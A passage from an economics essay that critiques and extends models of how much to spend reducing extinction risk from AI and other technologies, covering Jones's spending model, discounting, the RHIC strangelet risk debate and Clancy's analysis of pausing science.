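Jones rearranges this as s/(1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life), where η is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. He now puts consumption at $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a cautious η of 0.01 and a risk δ of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

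For the full model he needs to specify how spending affects risk. In his baseline the danger arrives after ten years, the risk without spending is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Each year's worth of GDP halves whatever is left of the removable part:

δ(s) = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10s).

The exponent, 10s, is the total spent over the decade, in years of GDP. Spending 10% of GDP each year therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones discounts by 1% a year and allows for the person being ten years older when the danger arrives, which together reduce the value of her life from 180 years of consumption to about 122. With γ = 2, he finds that she should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

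### Why 15.8% is too high on these assumptions

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only 1.2 years, less than the 1.58 years spent.

The cause is that Jones counts the effect of ten years of spending on the risk but includes only one year's lost consumption on the left side of his condition. Once both sides cover the same period, the first dollar spent returns about 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend is zero.

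Spending would be worthwhile if it were more effective. If halving the removable risk cost a tenth of a year's GDP instead of a whole year's, the best choice would be to spend about 2% of GDP a year. The table gives Jones's published results, followed by recalculations with matching units.

| | Jones's result | Matching units | Matching units, spending ten times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 | 2.0% |
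| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 | 1.1% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0 | 0.7% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0 | 2.7% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0 | 1.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 | 1.4% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3% | 0 | 1.1% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2% | 0 | 2.6% |
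| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0 | 4.5% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0 | 0.7% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 4.9% | 3.8% |

Jones also runs 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. On average, they justify spending 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of them justify spending at least 1%. With matching units, a rough calculation suggests that only about 15% would justify spending anything. His broader claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases therefore requires the spending to be about ten times as effective as he assumes.

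His August 2025 slides keep the same baseline but end with a more modest proposal. Jones writes that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. That would cost each American about $3,000 over a decade. At the model's value of life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.96%. Whether $100 billion a year could do that depends on safety research and regulation, and hardly at all on γ.

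### How much γ matters

In Jones's condition, γ affects only u′(c), the utility lost by giving up another dollar of consumption. The value of life is set separately in dollars, so it doesn't change with γ. Jones uses only γ = 2. Solving his published equation with other values gives spending of 18% of GDP for log utility (γ = 1) and 14% for γ = 3. With matching units and more effective spending, the result is within a tenth of a percentage point of 2% of GDP for all three values. A higher γ slightly reduces spending because cutting consumption hurts more.

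The effect of γ is a little larger if the technology also makes survivors richer, a benefit Jones leaves out of his baseline to be conservative. If their consumption grows by 10% a year for the 30 years they have left, the best amount to spend each year, again with the more effective spending, is 2.5% of GDP for log utility, 2.2% for γ = 2 and 2.1% for γ = 3. The person with log utility, who would accept the largest gamble, would also pay the most to make it safer, because she expects to gain more from surviving.

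Including future generations changes the best level of spending much more than changing γ does. In the last row of the table, Jones adds one generation the size of the present population and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. With matching units, this raises the best level of spending from zero to 4.9% of GDP.

### Lashkari's objections

In his conference discussion of the paper, Lashkari doubts Jones's comparison of AI risk with Covid-19. The pandemic caused identifiable deaths and had well-defined response costs, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what spending would achieve. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable and its catastrophes more concrete, yet he puts American spending on mitigation and prevention at only about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. But governments may be spending too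 little on the climate as well, so this figure doesn't show how much they should spend on AI risk.

Lashkari also questions the probabilities. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers gave a median existential risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect such answers, including overconfidence and sensitivity to how a question is worded. This criticism barely weakens Jones's baseline, which uses a risk of 1%, but spending would be much harder to justify if the risk were 0.1%.

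A more basic problem is that safety spending and AI development may not be separate choices, since most of the safety proposals Lashkari considers would also affect how AI develops. If a safety rule delays the technology by a year, people lose that year's benefits, and the size of that loss depends heavily on γ. Jones's model leaves out this loss because income in the model does not depend on safety spending.

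Lashkari also raises ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities themselves. It can increase or decrease safety spending. One way to model it is to assume that a person chooses the policy with the best result under the worst plausible probabilities. If she is unsure only whether the risk is 0% or 2%, she plans for 2% and spends more. But if she also thinks spending might be useless, the worst case is a high risk that money cannot reduce, and she spends nothing.

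Jones's August slides do not address these points directly, but they list related open questions, including whether to slow development, how to deal with races between companies, and whether a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research.

### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their proposals include better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

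A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, which is under 9 billion. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 lives on average among 330 million Americans. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

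The package passes the test even though most of these assumptions count against it. With a value of life of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The calculation does not involve γ. The package costs each American about $120 a year, too little to noticeably change the value of a dollar.

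The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, which is a judgement rather than an estimate from data. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their conservative figures, the package would still break even with a reduction of 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only people now alive count. They assume that each dollar lowers each American's risk of death about 11 times as much as the first dollar of spending does in Jones's baseline. That difference is enough to explain why their package passes while his baseline, with matching units, does not.

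### Growiec and Prettner's willingness to pay

Growiec and Prettner estimate the share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to eliminate a risk. With log utility, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, people would give up 87.5% to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and 25% to eliminate both a 1% risk of immediate extinction and another 1% risk 50 years later. For γ above 1, Growiec and Prettner conclude that people would give up almost everything. This conclusion depends on the very high value of life in their utility function.

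Setting v to 6 lowers the share of consumption a person would give up to remove the 10% risk, but only to 80% for log utility, 88% for γ = 2 and 81% for γ = 3. These shares remain high largely because consumption grows. At 30% growth a year, someone who gives up 80% of her consumption returns to today's standard of living in a little over five years. If consumption stayed constant, she would give up 45% with log utility and 38% with γ = 2.

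These figures are the most people would pay for complete safety. How much a government should spend also depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk. If no available measure would reduce it, the right budget is zero, however much people would pay to be safe. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, but their numbers support that conclusion only if more spending would substantially reduce the risk.

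### Why richer societies can afford more safety

Jones argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so a society may want to slow or even stop the development of dangerous technologies. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today (v = 6), a tenfold rise in consumption raises that to about 8 years with log utility, 69 with γ = 2 and 650 with γ = 3. With a high γ, a rich society would therefore give up a much larger share of its income than a poorer one for the same reduction in risk.

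Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build this effect into a model of the yearly risk of extinction, or hazard. Technology allows consumption of up to A, which grows at a constant rate g. Society consumes a fraction x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

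δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, and lowering x reduces it. The condition β > α means that better technology allows more consumption at the same hazard. If β were below α, consumption would have to fall as technology advanced to keep the hazard steady, and growth could not pay for safety whatever the value of γ.

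Let C = Ax be actual consumption and V the expected discounted value of the future. If society consumes 1% more of what is possible, it gains utility of about 1% of C·u′(C), but the hazard rises by about β%. The best policy balances the two:

C·u′(C) = β·δ·V.

With CRRA utility, C·u′(C) is C^(1−γ), so the best hazard is

δ = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

At first, society may be too poor to give up any consumption for safety. It uses each new technology fully, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises. On the assumptions of Jones's second model with γ = 2 and 2% growth, V is worth 325 years of current consumption. If β is 2, the planner starts giving up consumption once the hazard passes about 0.15% a year. The share of potential consumption she gives up then grows, and the hazard can fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets's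 idea that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

### Why long-run survival requires γ above 1

The probability of surviving forever is e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazard over all future years. Humanity therefore has a chance of surviving forever only if H is finite, which a falling hazard does not guarantee.

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling and V approaches a constant. C^(1−γ) keeps falling as consumption grows, so the hazard eventually falls at the steady yearly rate

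g·(γ − 1)(β − α)/(β + γ − 1).

H is then finite. With log utility, C·u′(C) is always 1, so the hazard falls only because V grows. V grows roughly linearly with time, so after many years the hazard is roughly proportional to 1/t. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so extinction is eventually certain. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive constant and extinction is again certain.

The table illustrates this with α = 1, β = 2 and g = 2%. The last column assumes that the hazard is 0.2% a year when it begins to fall steadily.

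| γ | Yearly growth of consumption | Yearly fall in the hazard | Chance of never suffering the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | shrinks towards zero | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 82% |

With a high γ, the planner protects the future because she gains so little from further consumption. She discounts the future as before and does not pursue long-run survival as a separate goal.

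*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that each additional unit of AI services has the same value no matter how much people already have, which removes the effect of wealth on the demand for safety.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and weakens their incentive to prevent it. In the formula for the best hazard, danger from other causes lowers V. If an unavoidable 1% yearly risk raises the total discount rate from 2% to 3%, V falls from 325 to 213 years of consumption at γ = 2, and the planner accepts a hazard about 50% higher. Confidence in a safer future raises V and justifies more spending now.

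The model has changed in response to criticism. An early draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019), already found that the hazard rises and then falls. In the 2020 version, consumption raises the hazard and spending on safety lowers it. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the worst dangers more plausibly come from technology than from consumption. The 2024 hazard function includes technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets his criticism. It does address the point about consumption, but the condition β > α remains an assumption. If new technologies create dangers faster than money can control them, a high γ will not make society safe.

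### Refusing a gamble while wanting growth

In Jones's second model, raising γ from 2 to 3 lowers the acceptable risk for faster growth from 4.9% to 1.9%. In the table above, the same change raises the chance of long-run survival from 74% to 82%. Both results occur because extra consumption adds little utility for people who are already rich. They have little reason to risk their lives for more of it, and they lose little utility by spending on safety instead.

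The models also differ in the risk that remains if society stops developing the technology. Jones's planner faces no danger from the technology if she does not use it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, dangerous technologies already exist, so the risk continues even if development stops. A constant hazard of 0.2% a year leaves a 14% chance of surviving 1,000 years. A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk.

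This argument applies to growth that speeds up safety along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)², so safety improves with time regardless of A. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite. If A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and extinction is certain. Speeding up dangerous technologies without speeding up protection can therefore reduce the chance of survival to zero.

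It also matters whether danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it. If introducing each new technology carries a fixed risk, as in the "Russian roulette" model in Jones's 2016 paper, introducing the same technologies sooner does not change the total risk, but stopping avoids the remaining risks. The one-time gamble on AI is of this kind, so the case for growth supports taking it only if AI would also make other dangers fall faster, by enough to offset the risk of introducing it.

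The example with γ = 2 shows how large that benefit could be. If AI doubled growth from 2% to 4% a year, and the hazard from other technologies therefore fell twice as fast, the chance of long-run survival would rise from 74% to 86%. A planner who cared only about that chance would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 14% in exchange for the increase. But most of the extra safety arrives over centuries, so a planner who discounts the future by 2% a year would accept a one-time risk of only about 1.5% for it, leaving aside any gain in consumption.

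## How much the future is worth

A planner who discounts the future by 2% a year gives almost no weight to anything more than a few centuries away. If humanity could last for millions of years, she ignores nearly everything that extinction would destroy. A more patient planner gives that loss more weight, and in some models she therefore accepts much less risk. In other models she accepts far more, depending mainly on whether the technology's benefits last as long as the future it endangers.

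In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1991) asks how careful people should be about nuclear power, genetic engineering and other activities that may affect humanity's chance of survival. By "extremely cautious" he means refusing to do anything that might lower that chance. He argues that whether people should go that far or merely be "very cautious" depends on whether the expected welfare of humanity is infinite or finite.

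### Infinite welfare and its paradox

Suppose the expected welfare of the whole future is W, and an activity adds p to the probability of extinction. The expected loss is p·W. If W is finite, this loss can be smaller than the benefit of the activity, so some risks are worth taking. If W is infinite, p·W is infinite for every p above zero, so no finite benefit can make up for even a one-in-a-trillion risk.

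Infinite future welfare leads to a paradox about what people alive today owe to later generations. As Ng points out, a small fraction of infinity is still infinite, so any sacrifice today, however large, would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival at all. But (1 − p) times infinity is also infinite, so the future with the added risk would be exactly as good as the future without it.

In Growiec and Prettner's analysis, welfare is infinite with or without the technology when γ = 0.7 and the discount rate is 0.2%, so they list the acceptable risk of immediate extinction as "not defined". But if the technology were certain to kill everyone eventually, the planner with the 0.2% rate would refuse it even if extinction were a million years away, because she would be exchanging infinite welfare for finite welfare.

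Ng concludes that expected welfare is probably finite, because population size and average welfare are both limited. People might transform themselves through genetic engineering, which would raise expected welfare enormously but leave it finite.

Those limits apply to welfare in any one year. Total welfare is finite only if the expected number of years is finite too. A constant extinction risk of 0.01% a year gives humanity 10,000 more years on average. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk can fall fast enough for humanity to have a 74% chance of surviving forever. The expected number of years is then infinite, and a planner who did not discount would face the paradox even though γ = 2 puts an upper limit on each year's utility. Ng's conclusion therefore also requires a lasting risk of extinction or a physical end to habitable conditions.

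Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, argues that future welfare should be discounted only because it may never happen, at 0.01% a year or less. But Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, accepts something like the market interest rate for future income and consumption. In the extinction models, γ already accounts for the lower value of a dollar to richer people, so the remaining choice is the discount rate for welfare. A constant level of welfare lasting forever is worth 50 years of it now at a rate of 2% a year, and 10,000 years at 0.01%.

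### Patience when utility has a ceiling

Jones's formula for a singularity shows how much this choice matters. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the highest acceptable risk is

δ\* = (1/7) × R/(R + g₀),

where R is the total discount rate and g₀ is growth without the technology. With g₀ at 2%, the cutoff is 7.1% if R is 2%, 4.8% if R is 1%, and 0.7% if R is 0.1%. As R approaches zero, so does the cutoff.

Jones explains that an infinite, effectively undiscounted future is at risk, while a singularity delivers only finite utility. This explanation is incomplete, because if the economy would not otherwise grow (g₀ = 0), the cutoff stays at 1/7, or 14%, at every discount rate, even though the future at risk is just as long and utility has the same ceiling. The table shows the difference, with welfare measured in years of today's consumption.

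| Total discount rate | What infinite consumption adds, with 2% ordinary growth | What extinction would destroy | Cutoff with 2% ordinary growth | Cutoff with no ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 350 | 7.1% | 14% |
| 1% | 33 | 700 | 4.8% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 48 | 7,000 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 70,000 | 0.07% | 14% |

With ordinary growth, people would approach the ceiling even without the technology, which only speeds this up. The total gain therefore cannot exceed 50 years of consumption, however much the planner cares about the future. Extinction would destroy the whole future, whose value rises as the discount rate falls. Without ordinary growth, the technology makes survivors better off in every future year, so both the gain and the possible loss rise as the discount rate falls.

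The cutoff approaches zero only if ordinary growth continues indefinitely. If growth of 2% a year stopped after a century, consumption would stay at 7.4 times today's level. Infinite consumption would then remain slightly better forever, and even the most patient planner would accept a risk of 1.9%, which is well below 14% but still above zero.

### Patience with log utility

With log utility, patience can raise the acceptable risk of extinction. When the technology raises growth from 1.75% to 30%, Growiec and Prettner's cutoff rises from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. They present it as a general result that more patient people accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their own cutoff for γ = 2 falls with patience, from about 13 in a million to 2 in a million.

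Log utility has no upper bound, so the advantage of faster growth gets larger every year. A patient planner gives more weight to the distant years, when that advantage is greatest. As the discount rate approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 1 − g₀/g_AI, or 94% for these growth rates. The value of life today, v, does not appear in this limit because the utility that growth eventually adds is so much larger than the utility people have now.

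This depends on growth that no physical economy could sustain. At a discount rate of 0.2%, half of the welfare gain from 30% growth comes more than 800 years from now, when consumption would be over 10¹⁰⁰ times today's level. The last row of the table instead assumes that consumption can never exceed a million times today's level. Consumption would reach that limit in 46 years with 30% growth and in about 790 years with ordinary growth.

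| Discount rate | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | 34% | 45% | 69% | 88% | – |
| The same with v = 6 | 47% | 59% | 78% | 91% | 94% |
| With v = 6 and a limit on consumption | 44% | 51% | 55% | 33% | 2.5% |

With the limit, greater patience first raises the cutoff and then lowers it. A planner with a discount rate of 1% cares a great deal about the centuries in which the technology would make people richer. At 0.01%, she cares mostly about later periods, when people would be equally rich either way, so the technology is again only a head start. The claim that patience favours the gamble under log utility therefore holds only if the two futures keep diverging for ever.

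If the technology is certain to kill everyone eventually, a more patient planner requires a longer delay before extinction, even with log utility. At 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner requires at least 30 years when her discount rate is 5%, and at least 267 years when it is 0.2%. At the lower rate she would accept an 88% chance of immediate extinction because humanity would have the whole future if it survived. Certain extinction later would remove the distant years that matter most to her.

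### Patience combined with longer lives

In Jones's model, consumption growth eventually cannot match the gain from a longer life, and a lower discount rate makes that gain count for much more. He keeps the assumption of a singularity and lowers the discount rate net of births, ρ − b, from 1% to −0.45%. This reduces the total discount rate without the technology from 2% to 0.55%.

| γ | Baseline | Baseline, death rate halved | Low discounting | Low discounting, death rate halved |
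|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

With the death rate unchanged, discounting the future less lowers every cutoff. If the death rate also falls from 1% to 0.5%, the cutoff passes 90% for every γ, and consumption contributes almost nothing to this result. The lower death rate reduces the total discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, so a constant level of welfare is worth 2,000 times its annual value instead of 182 times. Longer lives alone give a cutoff of 1 − 0.05/0.55, or 91%.

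The value of the future rises elevenfold because the technology makes the population grow faster if the birth rate stays constant. After 2,000 years, there would be about 22,000 times as many people as without the technology, and a planner with such a low discount rate gives considerable weight to years that distant.

In Jones's simpler example, where the population eventually levels off, the cutoff is only 50%. Suppose births and deaths would balance without the technology. If annual births stayed constant, the cutoff at γ = 2 with his low discount rate would be 34%, and it would approach 50% only as the discount rate approached zero. If births fell enough to keep the population on its old path, the cutoff would be 3.1%. Most of the 91% cutoff therefore depends on a judgement about the value of creating more people.

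If the discount rate were another 0.05 percentage points lower, welfare would be infinite with the technology but finite without it. The planner would then accept any risk short of certain extinction. This reverses Ng's worry, because infinite welfare favours the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find a similar problem outside these models. Versions of utilitarianism that rank options by expected value lead to what they call recklessness about creating good lives, which roughly means that a tiny chance of creating enough good lives can outweigh a certain good.

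### The collider debate

Physicists faced a practical version of Ng's question in 1999, before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York began colliding gold nuclei at very high energies in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people worried that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a particle of hypothetical "strange matter" that would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against this convincing. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. The Moon has survived them, and stars do not turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

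One group used the stars to calculate that the chance of a disaster during the collider's ten years of operation was below one in 50 million. The other group used the Moon and, under its most cautious assumptions, found an upper limit of one in 100,000. Both groups originally presented such limits as reassuring enough.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He multiplied the limits by a world population of 6 billion, which gives 120 expected deaths for the first and 60,000 for the second. He argued that Brookhaven would surely not have received permission to run an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so a limit of that size could not be reassuring by itself. The leader of the panel that assessed collider safety for CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

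Kent was right that the numbers had been misread. The group with the lower limit wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million periods of ten years, each with a risk of up to one in 50 million, so its calculation allowed for the Earth probably being destroyed in that time. The other group withdrew its reassuring descriptions after his criticism and made no further judgement about what risk was acceptable.

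The evidence, however, is consistent with a risk of exactly zero, as Kent repeatedly notes, so the limits are not estimates of the danger. He argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone must be willing to accept a risk of that size. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that the limits rest on physical assumptions. Physicists can normally ignore a hypothesis with a one-in-a-million chance of being true, but that chance is far too high when they want to show that the risk of ending the world is no more than one in 50 million.

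#### From expected deaths to future lives

Kent derives an acceptable risk from British rules for nuclear waste, which require efforts to reduce the risk of serious harm to the most exposed group until it is below one in a million a year. An accident might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to the whole world gives a maximum extinction risk of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

This result depends heavily on a strict rule. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing five people amounts to 0.000005 expected deaths a year, or $50 in expected damage if a life is worth $10 million. A rule that requires further precautions against so small a loss may suit nuclear waste, where safety is part of the design and the public is especially wary, but few other activities could meet it.

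The collider risk looks much smaller when measured by the value of a statistical life. An average American who values her life at $10 million would pay 20 cents to avoid a one in 50 million chance of death. If the experiment were worth more than that to each person, it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test that counted only people now alive. The 20 cents and the 120 expected deaths are both correct descriptions of the same risk.

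Counting future generations changes the calculation far more. Kent supposes that 10 billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, each living 100 years. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives, or 10 million for each person alive today, and lowers his acceptable risk from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. The same count raises the cost of the collider risk from 20 cents to $2 million for each person alive today.

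Kent accepts that this leaves out the benefits of the experiment, and that a small chance of a discovery that saves many future lives might offset a small chance of catastrophe. If nobody would otherwise make the discovery, every future generation gains from it, so counting future lives raises both the benefit and the harm. If physicists would make it ten years later by a safer route, the experiment brings only ten years of benefit, while extinction would remove all later generations. The second case seems more realistic for most experiments, so future lives are a strong reason to spend time on safety first. Kent thought further theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered the limits substantially.

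### When a pause in science would pay

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applies similar reasoning to scientific progress as a whole. The paper compares carrying on as usual with pausing science for one year. A year of science makes people richer and healthier, but it also brings forward by a year the time when many more people will be able to engineer dangerous viruses, so people face that danger for one extra year.

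Clancy bases the size of the danger on forecasts from a tournament of about 170 people, half of them subject experts and half superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). If engineered viruses could kill many people but not end civilisation, both groups' forecasts support continuing with science. The break-even point is an extra death rate of about 0.15% a year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.002% and the experts 0.04%.

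Extinction makes the result much less certain. Clancy assumes about a 2% chance each year of entering a completely different era, for example because of transformative AI, in which past trends are no longer a guide. If humanity survives until then, the value of that era is the same whether or not science paused. The benefits of a year of science therefore end when the new era begins, but extinction would prevent that era. The table shows how valuable the era must be, in years of the present world population's welfare, for a pause to break even.

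| Source of the forecast | Yearly extinction risk | Break-even value, simple model of health | Break-even value, more realistic model of health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Subject experts | 1 in 4,375 | 472 years | 95 years |

The break-even value of the future is roughly the benefit of a year of science divided by the extinction risk it adds. With the superforecasters' risk estimate and the more realistic model of health, the benefit is about 3% of a year's world welfare, or 11 days. Dividing 11 days by the added risk of 1 in 625,000 gives about 19,000 years of world welfare. If the true risk were ten times as high, the future would need to be worth only about a tenth as much to justify a pause.

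Clancy translates these values into discount rates by assuming that population stays constant and income grows 1% a year. A future worth 95 years of present welfare corresponds to a rate of 1.4%, and one worth 18,967 years to a rate of about 0.05%. In 2023, American government guidance recommended a rate of 1.1% for the longest-run effects, which makes the future worth about 130 years. Under the experts' forecast, that is enough to justify a pause with the more realistic model of health, but not with the simple one. It falls far short of justifying a pause under the superforecasters' forecast.

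With Ng's 0.01%, the value of the future depends heavily on income growth. If income stays constant, the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, which is too little to justify a pause on the superforecasters' forecast. If income grows by 1% a year forever, it is worth about 510,000 years, which is more than enough. The difference comes from log utility, which Clancy uses throughout. With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, so growth would add less to the value of the distant future, but the higher incomes from science would also bring less benefit.

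His utility function values a healthy year of life at 2, which in effect sets v = 2 instead of Jones's 6. A higher v would make the income gains from science smaller relative to the value of life and so lower the break-even values. Someone who accepts Jones's estimate should therefore be somewhat more willing to pause than the table suggests.

The potential value of the future also has no obvious upper limit. Clancy considers a one-in-a-trillion chance that people will colonise the galaxy, with a billion times today's population living for billions of years. The expected value of this chance is at least a million years of present welfare, which outweighs every number in the table. A planner who counts it would pause science under either forecast. Her decision would then depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate, and equally unlikely benefits of science could reverse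 it.

A pause is also justified only if it delays the danger. If the necessary knowledge is already public, or if AI will supply it anyway, a pause only forfeits a year of benefits. Clancy finds that in that case science is always worthwhile.

### Extinction from other causes

Other extinction risks that people cannot avoid, such as a collision with a large object from space, raise the discount rate and, as Ng notes, reduce how much people should sacrifice for later generations. Risks that people cause may have the opposite effect, since sacrifices today can reduce them.

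An unavoidable extinction risk can therefore make a planner less cautious about a new technology. In Jones's singularity model with γ = 2 and a total discount rate of 1%, adding an unavoidable extinction risk of 1% a year doubles the discount rate. The value of the future with infinite consumption then falls from 700 to 350 years of today's consumption, and the cutoff rises from 4.8% to 7.1%.

This argument is weaker than the "asteroid test" from the collider debate, which treats an artificial risk as acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent puts that natural risk at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. He rejects the test because an unavoidable danger does not normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. The discounting argument supports him here, because an asteroid risk of 10⁻⁸ a year hardly reduces the value of the future,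 even at Ng's discount rate of 0.01%.

A technology that removes other dangers is a different case. Let h be the yearly extinction risk from other causes and r the discount rate for all other reasons. If yearly welfare is constant, the future is worth 1/(r + h) years of it without the technology and 1/r years with it. The planner will accept a one-time risk of up to

p\* = h/(r + h).

| Yearly risk that the technology removes | r = 2% | r = 0.1% | r = 0.01% |
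|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 33% | 91% | 99% |

As with longer lives, these cutoffs do not depend on γ or v, but they rise steeply as the discount rate falls. With a yearly risk of 0.1% from other causes, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century but almost no chance of surviving 10,000 years. A planner who discounts the future by 2% a year gives little weight to that longer period. If she discounts by 0.01%, it accounts for most of what she values, and she would accept a 91% chance of immediate extinction to eliminate the yearly risk.

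That conclusion assumes that the technology removes the other danger completely and that the danger would otherwise last forever. If the technology only halved the 0.1% risk, the 91% cutoff would fall to 45%. If it removed the risk, but people would otherwise have eliminated it after 100 years, the cutoff could never exceed 9.5%, however patient the planner was. That is the chance that the danger would have killed everyone during the century. At Ng's discount rate, permanently removing a natural risk of 10⁻⁸ a year would justify a one-time risk of at most one in 10,000.

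In one version of Clancy's model, better scientific institutions still bring the dangerous period forward by a year, but they also lower the risk in each year of it. Since that period lasts about 50 years on average before a new era begins, an extra year raises the total risk by about 2%. Better science therefore has to cut the yearly risk by about 2% to improve humanity's chance of survival. Clancy estimates a reduction of only 0.26%, based on how much science has lowered ordinary mortality. That reduction raises his break-even values by about 17%, to 22,246 years for the superforecasters and 111 for the experts, but extinction risk is still a reason not to speed up science.

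## Risk aversion about total welfare

The discount rate affects how much welfare extinction would destroy, but not the planner's attitude to risking that loss. In every model so far, she is risk-neutral about total welfare, because γ reflects only how the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) uses an example to separate risk aversion from diminishing value. Sheila is a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected utility favours the second reserve, 50 to 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable. Diminishing value can't explain this caution, since the hundredth species is worth as much to her as the first. A planner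 who has already accounted for the falling value of consumption might still be cautious about the future of humanity in the same way.

### A second concave function

One way to model this caution is to work out welfare U for each outcome, as before, and then maximise the expected value of

1 − e^(−kU).

The number k measures aversion to risk in welfare. As k approaches zero, the planner becomes neutral again. Extinction still counts as zero.

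Take the gamble on a hundredfold rise in consumption, for which the cutoff with log utility and v = 6 is 43%. Average utility in a year is 6 without the technology and 6 + log 100, or 10.6, with it. The cutoff becomes

p\* = 1 − (1 − e^(−6k))/(1 − e^(−10.6k)),

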